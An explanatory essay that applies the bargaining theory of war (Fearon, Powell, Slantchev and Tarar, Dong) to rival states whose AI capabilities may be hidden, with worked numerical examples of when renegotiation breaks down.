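# How hidden AI capabilities can block step-by-step renegotiation between rival states

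## Why small shifts in power can be renegotiated when both sides see them

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats armed conflict as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as territory or control over a rule, and each could try to take it by force. The terms each will accept depend on what it expects to get by fighting. Much of the theory concerns what happens when one state is growing stronger, so the terms both accepted earlier no longer match what each could get by force.

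Two rival states can sometimes adjust the terms between them a little at a time as power shifts. This is incremental renegotiation, and the theory gives fairly exact conditions under which it fails. Those conditions are newly relevant because a state's power may come to depend on what its AI systems can do, and AI capability is easier to hide than an army. A developer can keep its best model unreleased, a test can miss what a model is able to do, and a better algorithm changes nothing that a satellite could photograph. Understanding the effects of hidden capabilities requires first understanding how states bargain when nothing is hidden.

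### The puzzle of costly breakdown

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) tries to explain why states keep fighting wars even though wars are costly. He illustrates the problem with two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. If they don't, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each of them ($50 minus the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

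In general, let p be the share that one side could expect from fighting, before costs; this is the balance. Let r be that side's cost of fighting and d its rival's. The first side will accept any deal worth more than p − r, and the rival will accept any deal that gives the first side less than p + d. The range between those limits has width r + d, which is both the joint cost of breakdown, c, and the surplus that an agreement saves. Whenever c is greater than zero, some deals are better for both sides than fighting.

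Fearon has to assume that some true odds of winning exist, that leaders do not enjoy risk, and that the parties can divide the stake finely. He thought they usually can, because states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal, because both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds as the war than to fight. But the loser may not honour the draw.

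So why does bargaining break down between rational states? Fearon gives two main answers.

One obstacle to a deal is private information, where one side knows something about the balance of power that the other doesn't, combined with a reason to misrepresent it. If each of the two people is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so on Fearon's account the disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. The better-informed side could share what it knows, but a state that wants a good deal gains by looking strong whether it is or not, and its rival knows this. In Fearon's example, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but Russia's leaders thought poorly of the Japanese army. Japan would have convinced nobody in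 Russia by announcing that its army was better than it looked, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

The other answer is the commitment problem, which arises even if both sides know everything. A state can promise not to use its future strength to demand better terms, but no court can enforce the promise. A declining state may therefore fight now, while its odds are good. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack.

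These explanations show how breakdown is possible. A later reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that his conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is rather like explaining why a coin landed heads.

### How large a shift forces a breakdown

In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) worked out how fast power must shift before the commitment problem makes breakdown certain. In the model, a rising state and a declining state divide a benefit of size 1 in every round of an endless negotiation. Either can fight instead. The winner takes the whole benefit in every later round, and fighting lowers the rising state's payoff by r and the declining state's by d per round from then on. The rising state would win with probability p if they fought now and p + Δ if they fought in the next round, so Δ is the shift in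 power per round. Both states value a benefit in the next round at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is a little under 1.

The declining state compares two things. If it fights now, it can expect

(1 − p − d) / (1 − δ)

over the whole future. If it waits, the best it can hope for is the entire benefit this round and, from the next round on, whatever remains after the rising state has received as much as it could then get by fighting:

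1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ − r)] / (1 − δ)

When the first quantity is larger than the second, no offer can keep the declining state from fighting. Rearranging gives Powell's condition:

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr

The term (1 − δ)p is what the declining state gains by taking the whole benefit for one round. If the states care a good deal about the future, δ is close to 1 and this term is close to zero, so the condition for certain breakdown is approximately that the shift per round exceeds the joint cost of breakdown.

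Take δ = 0.99, p = 0.5 and d = r = 0.05. If one round's benefits are worth 1, the whole stream is worth 100, and the declining state can get 45 by fighting at once. Suppose that Δ = 0.15. In the next round the rising state could get 60 by fighting, which would leave at most 40 for the declining state. Even if the declining state took all of this round's benefits, waiting would bring it at most 1 + 0.99 × 40, or 40.6, so it fights now. Both states would have done better with a permanent even split, worth 50 to each. The rising state would gladly promise one today, but it would not keep the promise a round later, when it could get 60 by force.

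Now let Δ = 0.01. The rising state can then get only 46 by fighting in the next round, so waiting could be worth as much as 54.5 to the declining state, more than the 45 it would get by fighting now. The right-hand side of the condition is 0.1045 in both cases, while the left-hand side is 0.1485 for the large shift and 0.0099 for the small one. The two sides are equal at a shift of about 0.106 per round.

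A small shift in power does not guarantee peace. The 54.5 is the most the declining state can get, its payoff if everything goes its way. Powell's condition is sufficient for breakdown but not necessary, so a shift below the line can still end in a fight, even though this argument does not show that it must.

Nor does it help to look one round ahead if the rise goes on for years. The same reasoning applied k rounds ahead, for a rise that lasts at least that long, makes breakdown certain when

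δᵏ(p + kΔ − r) > p + d

With a shift of 0.01 per round and the other numbers unchanged, this inequality first holds at a horizon of 28 rounds, when the rising state's odds have climbed from 0.50 to 0.78. If a round is a month, that is a little over two years of steady and fully visible change. The political scientist Colin Krainin has argued more generally that slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they go on long enough. At 0.005 per round the inequality never holds, however long the rise lasts, because the declining state enjoys good terms for so long that the eventual loss matters little to it. So "small" has to mean small relative to the joint cost and slow relative to how heavily the states discount the future.

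Powell doubted that ordinary rivalries involve shifts in power large enough to cause war in this way. He recalled his earlier suggestion that the shifts in military power caused by different rates of economic growth are too small, though he granted that it is extremely hard to find plausible values for the parameters of such a simple model. His doubt applies to AI only if AI shifts the balance of power about as fast as economic growth does.

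### Concessions that make the other side stronger

In Powell's model, power shifts regardless of what the states agree. But concessions often shift power themselves, as when a state gives up territory from which its rival can then raise more troops. This might seem to rule out adjusting in small steps, since each concession puts the rival in a position to demand more.

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) found that states can avoid war even when the thing they are dividing affects their future power. In each round of the model, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights, with odds of winning that depend on the previous round's division. War does not occur if the states are not risk-seeking, they can divide the stake as finely as they like, and the odds change continuously with the holdings. The proposing state takes a slice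 too small to be worth fighting over, and then another.

The amount of territory that changes hands each round can be very small. In the simplest case, a state's odds of winning equal its share of the territory, and the proposing state gains c₂(1 − δ)² per round, where c₂ is the other side's one-time cost of war. Suppose δ is 0.99 and a war costs the other side five times the per-round benefit of holding all the territory, which is equivalent to losing 0.05 of that benefit every round forever. The proposing state then gains 0.0005 of the territory per round, and if it starts with half, it needs about a thousand rounds to absorb its rival. If territory had no effect on power, the proposing state would gain 0.05 at once and nothing after that. The weaker side concedes less each round because it expects later demands, but it still eventually loses all its territory.

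Repeated concessions lead to a stable division of territory when gaining more territory only slightly improves a state's odds of winning a war. When a small gain improves those odds a lot, the state that starts ahead ends up with nearly all of the other's territory, so the weaker state can do badly even if peace holds.

Fearon's result fails when a small concession can cause a large jump in power. His examples are strategic territory such as the Golan Heights and an imagined pair of states separated by a river, where a foothold on the far bank opens the way to total conquest. If one state already prefers fighting to the current division, the other may refuse even a tiny concession of this kind because it knows the concession would let its rival demand much more. The same happens if the stake can only be divided into discrete pieces, however small, and the states are patient enough. Advanced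 chips are a fair AI counterpart to territory because a state that lets its rival buy more of them hands over something valuable that also strengthens the rival in the next round. Power would jump if some quantity of chips were enough to reach a decisive new capability and slightly fewer were not.

### What both sides have to know

Both sides in these models know p and Δ. Powell explicitly assumes that the starting odds, the shift per round and the length of the rise are common knowledge, so each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Fearon's two states also agree on how holdings translate into odds.

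The calculations above depend on both states seeing the shift in power. The declining state with 45 in hand keeps negotiating because it can see that its rival will be able to get 46 next round, not 60. The rising state knows how much to demand only because it knows what its rival would get by fighting. A state that had to guess p would have to choose between making a generous offer and risking a fight by offering less.

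In an AI rivalry, p is the share that the rising side could expect if bargaining ended and each side relied on its own power, which depends on more than the odds of winning a battle. AI could raise p by improving weapons and military planning, by helping a state break into its opponent's networks or protect its own, and by increasing the economic output that pays for everything else. It could also speed up research, including research on the next AI model, and a lead there would raise Δ along with p.

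Breakdown also includes more than war. Powell's general version of the condition applies to coups, civil wars over secession, and political parties that bind their successors with rigid rules. In each case, one side uses its power to lock in a share and destroys part of the total by doing so. Between AI rivals, breakdown could mean withdrawal from an agreement, an unrestrained race, sabotage of a data centre or a preventive strike.

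The size of the shift that can be renegotiated depends on which of these options is available. If both sides' costs fall from 0.05 to 0.01, the threshold in Powell's condition drops from a shift of about 0.106 per round to about 0.025. A shift too small to be worth a war might therefore still be worth sabotage, provided the sabotage locks in an outcome.

A rival can see data centres in satellite images and estimate their computing capacity from those images and public records. It is far harder to tell from a distance which algorithms run there or what the resulting systems can do, and it will get harder if developers keep their most advanced models in-house for longer. A few spies in the leading project would supply much of the missing information. Without them, a state may have a good estimate of its rival's hardware but a poor one of p.

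More openness is the natural remedy and, other things equal, probably lowers the risk, but it may not. The states in Powell's model have full information and fight because both can see what is coming. A government that learns how quickly its rival is gaining may discover that the shift is too large to renegotiate. Powell partly explains the approach of the Second World War in Europe this way. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government became increasingly confident that it understood him and was unwilling to satisfy him.

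## What happens when one side does not know the current balance

Suppose one of two rival states cannot see whether the other has pulled ahead. It believes there is a probability h that the rival has a hidden advantage worth g and could expect a share of p + g if bargaining ended. Otherwise, with probability 1 − h, the rival is level and could expect only p. The rival knows which is true. The uninformed state makes one offer. If the rival refuses, bargaining breaks down and each side gets the share its power brings, minus its own cost. As before, the rival's cost is r, the uninformed state's is d, and the joint cost is c = r + d.

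### Safe offers and low offers

A level rival will accept any offer of at least p − r, while a rival that is ahead will accept only p + g − r or more. The only two offers worth considering are therefore a safe offer of p + g − r, which the rival accepts in either case, and a low offer of p − r, which only a level rival accepts. An offer in between gives a level rival more than it needs, and a rival that is ahead still rejects it. Both reject anything below p − r.

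Compared with the safe offer, the low offer saves the uninformed state g if the rival is level. If the rival is ahead, it refuses, and the uninformed state ends up with 1 − p − g − d instead of the 1 − p − g + r that a safe offer would have left it. The difference is r + d, the whole joint cost. So the low offer pays when

(1 − h)g > hc

This result is familiar in bargaining theory, and Slantchev and Tarar call it the risk-return trade-off. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, they write that the uninformed state takes the risk when h is below g / (g + c).

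In this example, p = 0.5, r = d = 0.05 (so c = 0.10) and h = 0.3. These numbers, like the others in this derivation, are illustrative. If g = 0.03, the uninformed state gets 0.52 from a safe offer and an average of 0.511 from a low offer, so it makes the safe offer. If g = 0.10, it gets only 0.45 from a safe offer. A low offer gets it 0.55 seven times in ten and 0.35 otherwise, an average of 0.49, so it makes the low offer and talks fail 30% of the time.

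When they do fail, the uninformed state is 0.10 worse off than if it had played safe, while the rival gets 0.55 either way. Neither state made a mistake, because the uninformed state knew the odds and chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

### From a hidden gap to a hidden lead

The gap g becomes easier to think about as time. If power shifts by Δ a month and the rival has L months of progress that the other side has not seen, then g = ΔL, and the low offer pays when

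L > hc / [(1 − h)Δ]

With Δ = 0.01 and the other numbers unchanged, any hidden lead above about 4.3 months brings a risk of breakdown.

A visible shift of 0.01 a month is far below Powell's threshold of about 0.106. Even if all 4.3 months of progress arrived in a single visible jump, the balance would move by only 0.043, less than half the threshold, and two states that could both see the jump could still renegotiate. The talks are in danger because one state has to guess the current balance.

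The shortest hidden lead that makes a low offer worthwhile depends heavily on h and c. The table gives this lead in months, for Δ = 0.01 a month.

| Joint cost of breakdown (c) | h = 0.1 | h = 0.3 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 5.6 | 21.4 | 50 |

Doubling the pace of change halves every entry.

Across the columns, the less likely a state thinks a hidden lead is, the shorter the lead at which it will gamble on a low offer. If its belief is accurate, its talks also fail less often, because they break down only when the rival really is ahead. But a state that puts the chance at 0.1 when it is really 0.3 will start making low offers at a lead of about a month, and its rival will refuse 30% of them. Complacency about secret progress is therefore dangerous in this model, but a suspicious state that always makes the safe offer gives a level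 rival concessions for a lead the rival doesn't have.

A real government would have to consider more than two possible leads. Suppose it thinks that every lead from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. Its best offer then satisfies rivals with leads of up to c/Δ, which is ten months here. A larger offer would prevent some breakdowns, but the government would lose more by conceding extra to rivals who would have settled anyway. Talks fail one time in six if the maximum lead is 12 months, and half the time if it is 20 months.

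### Ruinous breakdowns and cheap ones

If breakdown means nuclear war, c may be larger than everything the two sides are bargaining over. With c = 2 and h = 0.3, a low offer would be worthwhile only if the hidden advantage exceeded 0.86. A rival that starts level can gain at most 0.5, so the uninformed state always makes the safe offer. Fearon finds a similar limit, since an uninformed state's best demand carries some risk of war provided that its own costs of war are not too large. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the prospect of a fight to the finish should make a settlement more attractive.

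This protection is incomplete. At c = 2 and g = 0.10, the uninformed state would still make the low offer if it thought the chance of a hidden lead was below about 5%. The derivation assumes that leaders are neutral about risk, but real leaders might refuse to accept a small probability of catastrophe for slightly better terms.

Leaving an agreement brings much smaller losses than war. At c = 0.02 and h = 0.3, a hidden lead of less than a month is enough to make the low offer worthwhile. Each failure destroys little, and the expected joint loss is 0.006 of the stake, compared with 0.03 when c is 0.10. So between nuclear-armed rivals, a hidden lead is more likely to end an agreement than to start a war, unless ending the agreement itself makes war more likely.

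### When the informed side makes the demand

So far the uninformed state has made the offer. Suppose instead that the rival makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. A rival that is only level would like to appear ahead, so the uninformed state can't accept every high demand.

In one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing, each kind of rival demands the most that its true position would justify, which is p + d for a level rival and p + g + d for one that is ahead. The uninformed state refuses the higher demand with probability g / (g + c), just often enough that a level rival gains nothing by bluffing. At g = 0.10 it refuses half of these demands, so 15% of all talks fail. At g = 0.03 about 7% still fail, even though the uninformed state would have made a safe offer if it had been the one making the offer.

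There is also a peaceful equilibrium in which, at g = 0.10, both kinds of rival can demand 0.58. The uninformed state learns nothing from the demand and accepts it because the remaining 0.42 equals what it would expect on average from a breakdown. The theory gives no strong reason to predict one equilibrium over the other. Slantchev and Tarar cite a similar finding from Tarar's earlier work with Bahar Leventoğlu: the risk-return trade-off is the only possible outcome when one side has all the bargaining power, but otherwise there can be several equilibria, some without it. So a risk of breakdown becomes unavoidable at 4.3 months under one bargaining procedure, but under another it can begin earlier or not arise.

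### Doubt on both sides

Suppose each state independently has a hidden advantage of g with probability h, and the rival infers nothing from the offer it receives. A state with a hidden advantage loses less from a breakdown, so it is more willing to risk one. It makes the low offer if (1 − h²)g > hc, which at the earlier numbers requires g to exceed about 3.3 months. A state without a hidden advantage becomes more cautious and makes the low offer only if (1 − h − h²)g > hc, which requires g to exceed about 4.9 months. Above 4.9 months, both kinds of state make the low offer, and talks fail 30% of the time, as before.

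Political scientists call this situation mutual optimism. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In Fearon's model, each side demands at least its own estimate of its share minus its costs, so no division can satisfy both once the two estimates add up to more than 1 + c. If each state counted its own hidden progress and assumed the other had none, no agreement would be possible at c = 0.10 once their hidden leads added up to more than ten months.

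Fearon points out that rational leaders with private information should distrust their own estimates, because they know the other side has private information too. He also separates private information from two other sources of disagreement, emotional commitment and the complexity of predicting a war. Two governments could read the same AI test results and disagree about what they mean for a conflict. Fearon would attribute that disagreement to limited reasoning, and sharing more data wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

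Scholars have disagreed about whether mutual optimism can cause war between fully rational states. Mark Fey and Kris Ramsay argued that it can't, because war requires both sides to be willing, and a state that learned from its opponent's readiness to fight that it had been too optimistic would return to negotiations. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the uninformed state's low offer is the mechanism by which mutual optimism leads to war. In their model, the uninformed state is optimistic when it thinks its opponent is unlikely enough to be strong that a low offer is worth the risk, and the informed state is optimistic when it really is strong. War occurs if and only if both are optimistic.

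They concede that a refusal can end the uninformed state's optimism. If there are only two kinds of rival, a state whose low offer is rejected learns that its rival is ahead, and would then prefer to make the safe offer if it still could. With three kinds, it may still prefer a risky offer. In their example, the rival's chance of winning is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and a state whose low offer has failed would next try a middling offer, which the strongest rival would also refuse.

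Slantchev and Tarar also consider a case in which the uninformed state can always keep the talks going after a refusal. Every equilibrium is then peaceful, but the terms never change, because a state content with the existing terms has no reason to concede anything when its rival can't walk out. They regard this result as absurd. In their model, states renegotiate only because talks can break down, so the power to end talks can't simply be removed. A state can quit an AI agreement without its rival's consent, which puts such agreements closer to Slantchev and Tarar's assumptions than to Fey and Ramsay's.

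Mutual optimism can survive when everyone can see which side is stronger. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, models two states that bargain over two rounds and are unsure of each other's capabilities and resolve. The stronger state makes a harsh offer, hoping its opponent will collapse in the first battle. The weaker state refuses, hoping that it will survive and that its opponent will then tire of fighting. Debs applies the model to the Pacific War of 1941–45. By the same logic, a visible lead in chips wouldn't rule out mutual optimism if the state with fewer chips had a hidden advantage elsewhere.

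Adjustable terms matter a great deal here because a compromise on fixed terms can unravel when each side's strength is hidden. Carrillo and Palfrey's *The Compromise Game* analyses a game in which each player privately knows its own strength and chooses between fighting and a compromise with a fixed payoff. The players avoid conflict only if both compromise, and in the only equilibrium everybody fights. A player's willingness to compromise matters only if the other player is willing too, and the willing players would be the weaker ones. The strongest of them would therefore do better to fight. That leaves a weaker group, whose strongest member would also do better to fight, and so on until nobody compromises. An AI agreement with fixed equal limits could face some of this pressure, since the states most willing to sign would be those with the least hidden capability. A safe offer stops the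 unravelling by giving the strong rival good enough terms to stay.

### Bargaining with hidden strength in the laboratory

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested this kind of bargaining in twelve sessions of twelve participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each round, two anonymous participants bargained over how to divide 100 points. Each knew whether they were strong or weak, but not the other's strength. If they failed to agree, the prize shrank to 70 points. A strong participant then took all 70 against a weak one, and two of equal strength got 35 each.

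In some rounds the two sides could send each other a message about their strength before making their demands. When the chance of being strong was one half, 57% of these pairs settled peacefully; when it was one third, 49% did. In other rounds they reported their strength to a computer mediator, which followed published rules to propose a split or declare that it would not mediate. With this mediator, peace could in theory be reached in 87.5% of cases when the chance of being strong was one half and 77.8% when it was one third, but the actual figures were 55% and 46%.

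The mediator made people more honest. When participants had even odds of being strong, weak ones admitted their weakness to the mediator 57% of the time, compared with 31% when they wrote directly to their opponent. But strong participants who had told the truth rejected more than a third of the even splits the mediator proposed. Pairs of strong participants settled least often, and pairs of weak ones were about 61 percentage points more likely to settle, after controlling for the type of communication and other features of the design.

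Although conflict destroyed 30% of the prize, three times the combined loss in the worked example, about half of the pairs failed to agree. Every version of the experiment kept strength private, so it is unclear how many of those pairs would have fought even if they had known each other's strength.

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) separated the effects of private information from those of the commitment problem in laboratory experiments. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and also treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. Quek's experiments are the closest laboratory test of the claim that hiding a shift in power makes it more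 dangerous, and they do not support that claim. They don't prove that secrecy is harmless, since an experiment can miss a real effect.

### Shared uncertainty

The derivation above assumes that the rival knows whether it is ahead. Suppose instead that neither side knows, and both put the probability that the rival is ahead at h. Each then values a breakdown as if the balance were p + hg, so the uninformed state can offer p + hg − r and the rival will accept. With g = 0.10 and the other numbers unchanged, the offer is 0.48. This leaves the uninformed state 0.52, more than it could get from either a safe or a low offer to a rival that knew the truth. Talks never fail, even though the balance is as uncertain as before, because neither side has private information that would lead it to refuse terms the other thinks fair.

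A hidden AI capability can be less dangerous to bargaining when its developer does not know about it either. A government that knows its best unreleased model is well ahead has private information. If neither government knows what that model could do with better tools or further training, the uncertainty is shared, at least until one of them finds out.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) goes further and argues that shared uncertainty can be valuable in itself. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The paper's main example is a deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources before either knows which of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly everything.

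In the example, the winner of the race controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser controls 1. Both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. If each has an even chance of winning, the race is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each of them 5,000. Two hundred units would be enough to make both indifferent between racing and making a deal, so the surplus from a deal is 9,800 units, or 98% of the total.

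The surplus shrinks as the odds become lopsided, from 60.2% when one side has a 90% chance of winning to 36.9% at 95% and 8.8% at 99%. Waiting for more information therefore leaves both sides worse off on average. Suppose the odds are even today and next year's news will give one side or the other a 90% chance. Each side is equally likely to be favoured, but either way the surplus falls from 98% to about 60%.

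These large gains depend on how the example treats risk. Forethought assumes that both powers strongly dislike risk and that the winner takes practically everything. A power that valued 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000 would gain nothing from the deal. In the worked derivation, which assumes that states are neutral about risk, the surplus is c whatever the balance, so shared uncertainty neither increases nor reduces it.

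The two sides also have to agree on the odds. An even split suits each side as long as its own chance of winning is below about 92%. If one side privately saw a result that raised its chance to 95%, it would reject the split, and only the side likely to lose would still want to sign.

Even a deal made in time runs into the commitment problem once one side learns that it is winning. Forethought suggests that both sides could grow in proportion while monitoring each other, so that no single act of cheating could be decisive. It also considers renegotiating in stages, but whichever side was stronger at the review would get better terms, so the deal would lose much of its value as insurance. Both sides might also race to be stronger by the time of the review. Forethought accepts that the technologies one side would need to break away could be fairly easy to build up in secret.

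## Hidden progress across several rounds of bargaining

States that deal with each other for years can usually bargain over several rounds. A government that offers too little this month can offer more next month if its rival's answer suggests a hidden advantage, so enough rounds could bring the terms into line with the real balance of power. But an answer is informative only if a rival that is ahead would respond differently from one that is level, and both kinds of rival have reasons to imitate each other.

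### What a state learns from its offers

Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models a state that is growing weaker and does not know what its rising rival wants. The declining state would rather satisfy a rival with limited aims than fight it, but it would rather fight a rival with unlimited aims, and do so early, because its odds are getting worse. If it stands firm early, it will be stronger in any war that follows, but it is also more likely to fight an unnecessary one. In equilibrium, it generally tries a series of concessions first.

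The concessions are partly a way to find out how dissatisfied the rival is. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell describes such offers as screening. The uninformed state gradually improves its offers, hoping to concede as little as possible, and the least dissatisfied rivals settle first. The longer a rival keeps demanding more, the more likely it is that no offer will satisfy it.

For illustration, suppose the declining state starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that its rival's aims are unlimited. Each concession has a 50% chance of satisfying a rival with limited aims and no chance of satisfying one with unlimited aims. A second demand raises the estimate to 46%, a third to 63% and a fourth to 77%. Suppose also that the declining state's prospects in a war worsen by 0.01 of the stake each round, and that avoiding war leaves it 0.05 better off. Leaving aside the value of the concessions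 themselves, conceding again is worthwhile until the estimate passes 67%. The state therefore concedes three times and refuses the fourth demand. In 23% of the cases that get that far, the rival's aims were limited and it might have settled for a little more. If the state's prospects worsened by 0.02 a round, it would concede only once.

Powell was thinking of Britain in the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought this might be only the first step in an expansion eastwards, but he warned against rushing to conclusions. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, he could see no "way of accommodating him".

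In Powell's 1996 model, a state is unsure what its rival wants, whereas a hidden AI capability leaves it unsure how strong its rival is. A rival's aims may stay the same for years, but its capability can change while the other side is still trying to estimate it. A government that needs ten rounds of bargaining to learn how capable its rival was at the start still doesn't know how capable the rival is now.

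A refusal is also less informative when the talks continue after it. In the single-offer derivation, a refusal ended the talks, so only a rival that was ahead would refuse the low offer. If a refusal instead brings a better offer a month later, a level rival has good reason to refuse too. With the earlier numbers, it can turn down a share of 0.45 now and hold out for 0.55 in every later round. At δ = 0.99, the increase is worth 9.9 times one round's benefits, and the rival loses at most 0.45 by waiting. Powell recalls that economists once expected private information to explain delay in bargaining easily, and that the explanation proved far from straightforward.

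Refusing an offer becomes convincing when it hurts the side that refuses. Fearon observed that after a few years of civil war, fighters on both sides of an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite well. Two governments negotiating over AI would presumably like to learn these things about each other without fighting.

### Why a stronger state may accept modest terms

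A rival that is ahead may also accept an offer well below what it could get by force. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager describes how states that are resolved to fight may imitate states that are not, to catch the other side unprepared. In most signalling models, the weak imitate the strong instead. Trager's result concerns willingness to fight rather than capability, but he relates it to Ritter's argument that states sometimes keep alliances secret to stop potential adversaries from taking countermeasures, even though a secret alliance does little to deter them.

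Suppose a state grows strong enough each month to claim another 0.01 of the monthly stake, but hides this for a year and asks for no change in its terms. By the twelfth month its terms are 0.12 below what its strength would justify, and over the year it has given up 0.78 of one month's stake compared with a state that rose openly and collected each gain as it came. But if its rival would have blocked an open rise, perhaps by sabotage, secrecy protects a permanent gain of 0.12 a month, worth about 10.6 months' stake after discounting. A state whose rise nobody could stop would not have this reason to wait, and would do better to show its strength and ask for more.

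A rival with a hidden lead may accept a low offer to keep its secret, so an acceptance is weaker evidence that the rival is level. A government might put the chance of a hidden lead at 30%. If a rival that is ahead always refused the low offer, an acceptance would prove that the rival was level. If such a rival accepts four times in five, an acceptance lowers the estimate only to 26%. Later acceptances may not lower it further, because a rival with a secret to protect is more likely to choose once and then accept every offer until it is ready. If four in five such rivals do that and the rest refuse at the start, the estimate is still 26% after a year of monthly offers. If the rival instead chose afresh each month, twelve acceptances would lower the estimate to about 3%.

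One response to possible deception is limited containment short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. In the model, limited containment reduces the rising state's incentive to send dishonest cooperative signals, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. Restrictions on chip exports might have a similar effect in an AI rivalry, but they would do less to show how far ahead a cooperative rival already was, since a state can have both benign intentions and a hidden lead.

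### Capability that works in secret and capability that needs deployment

Meeting more often makes visible change easier to handle. If two states renegotiate every two weeks instead of every month, a shift of 0.01 a month becomes 0.005 per round, while Powell's threshold hardly changes because it consists almost entirely of the costs of breakdown. But a hidden lead that has grown at the same rate for a year is 0.12 however often the states meet, and extra meetings reduce it only if they also bring information.

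The effect of disclosing a lead of that size depends on whether the capability was already usable. Suppose it was, and the rival could have expected 0.62 rather than 0.50 if bargaining had ended at any time in the past month. Disclosure changes the other state's beliefs but not the balance of power. The rival will now accept no less than 0.57, which leaves 0.43 for the other state. Fighting would give that state only 0.33, so it is better off conceding, even though it must give up a good deal at once. The danger was greatest before the disclosure, when the state might have made a low offer because it didn't know about the capability.

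Now suppose that the same twelve months of progress add nothing to the rival's power until it deploys them. The balance is still 0.50, and the other state can get 0.45 per round by fighting today. After deployment, it can again expect only 0.43 per round. If one round's benefits are worth 1, fighting now is worth 45, while waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.99 × 43, or 43.6. A state that knows what is coming therefore does better to fight before the release. The rival's research advanced by only 0.01 a month, but deployment shifts the balance by 0.12 in one round. That exceeds both the joint cost of fighting, 0.10, and the exact threshold of about 0.106, which ten months of stored progress would not quite have reached.

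So the argument that small shifts are safe depends on when progress turns into power. If one side saves up its progress and uses it all at once, the balance of power can jump even when research advances smoothly.

The rising state could promise to deploy gradually. Under the condition for several rounds, spreading the 0.12 evenly over four months or more would avoid certain breakdown, provided that no further progress followed. If research continues to add 0.01 a month, the condition for certain breakdown holds at a horizon of 8 months even when the store is spread over a whole year, compared with 28 months with no store to release. But nothing binds the rising state to its timetable once the talks are over.

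Real AI capabilities probably vary in how soon they add to a state's power and how easily outsiders can notice them. A model that finds flaws in foreign networks can be useful to its owner without leaving the laboratory that trained it. A model that could raise industrial output or improve an army's logistics has little effect until factories and military units adopt it. Adoption takes time, and outsiders may notice it. A model that speeds up AI research is useful at once, but most of the power it adds comes with later models.

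An outside government that hears of a hidden model may not know whether its rival can already use the model or still has to deploy it. If it wrongly assumes that the model still needs deployment, it may attack expecting 0.45 and get 0.33. It may also hear nothing until the deployment is complete. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that the chance of presenting a large shift in power as a fait accompli can tempt states to attempt one.

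### Delays that may be deliberate

A state that needs time to turn hidden progress into power can gain it by slowing down the talks. Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, models a state that cannot tell whether its rival is stalling or has run into a genuine obstacle. The rival is either a rising state, which can use a delay to complete its rise, or a static one, which wants a quick settlement because the existing terms give it less than its power would justify. Delays also happen by accident, with a probability both sides know. When talks stall, the state facing the delay must decide whether to wait or fight.

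In Dong's example, the rival would at first get 0.35 of the prize by fighting, and the other state would get 0.50. The rival receives 0.30 under the existing terms, and talks stall by accident 45% of the time. If the rival's rise would increase its 0.35 to 0.80, Dong's formulas imply that the other state would tolerate accidental delays as long as it could see the cause of each delay and put the chance of a rising rival below 44%. The limit falls to 26% when it can't see the cause.

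Hiding the cause of a delay therefore has opposite effects on either side of 26%. Below 26%, a rising rival always stalls, the other state always waits, and the rival completes its rise peacefully. If causes were visible, the rival would complete its rise only when an accidental delay gave it the chance. Between 26% and 44%, the other state would wait out a delay it knew was accidental. When it can't tell, it fights after any delay, so it sometimes fights static rivals that were stuck for ordinary reasons.

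In a longer version of the model, a rising state has some probability of completing its rise each period. If accidental delays are rare enough, each delay makes the state's excuses harder to believe. For example, if accidental delays happen 45% of the time and a rising state has a 10% chance of completing its rise each period, each further delay without a visible rise doubles the odds that the rival is stalling. A suspicion of 10% grows to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. The other state loses patience sooner when it expects a larger rise.

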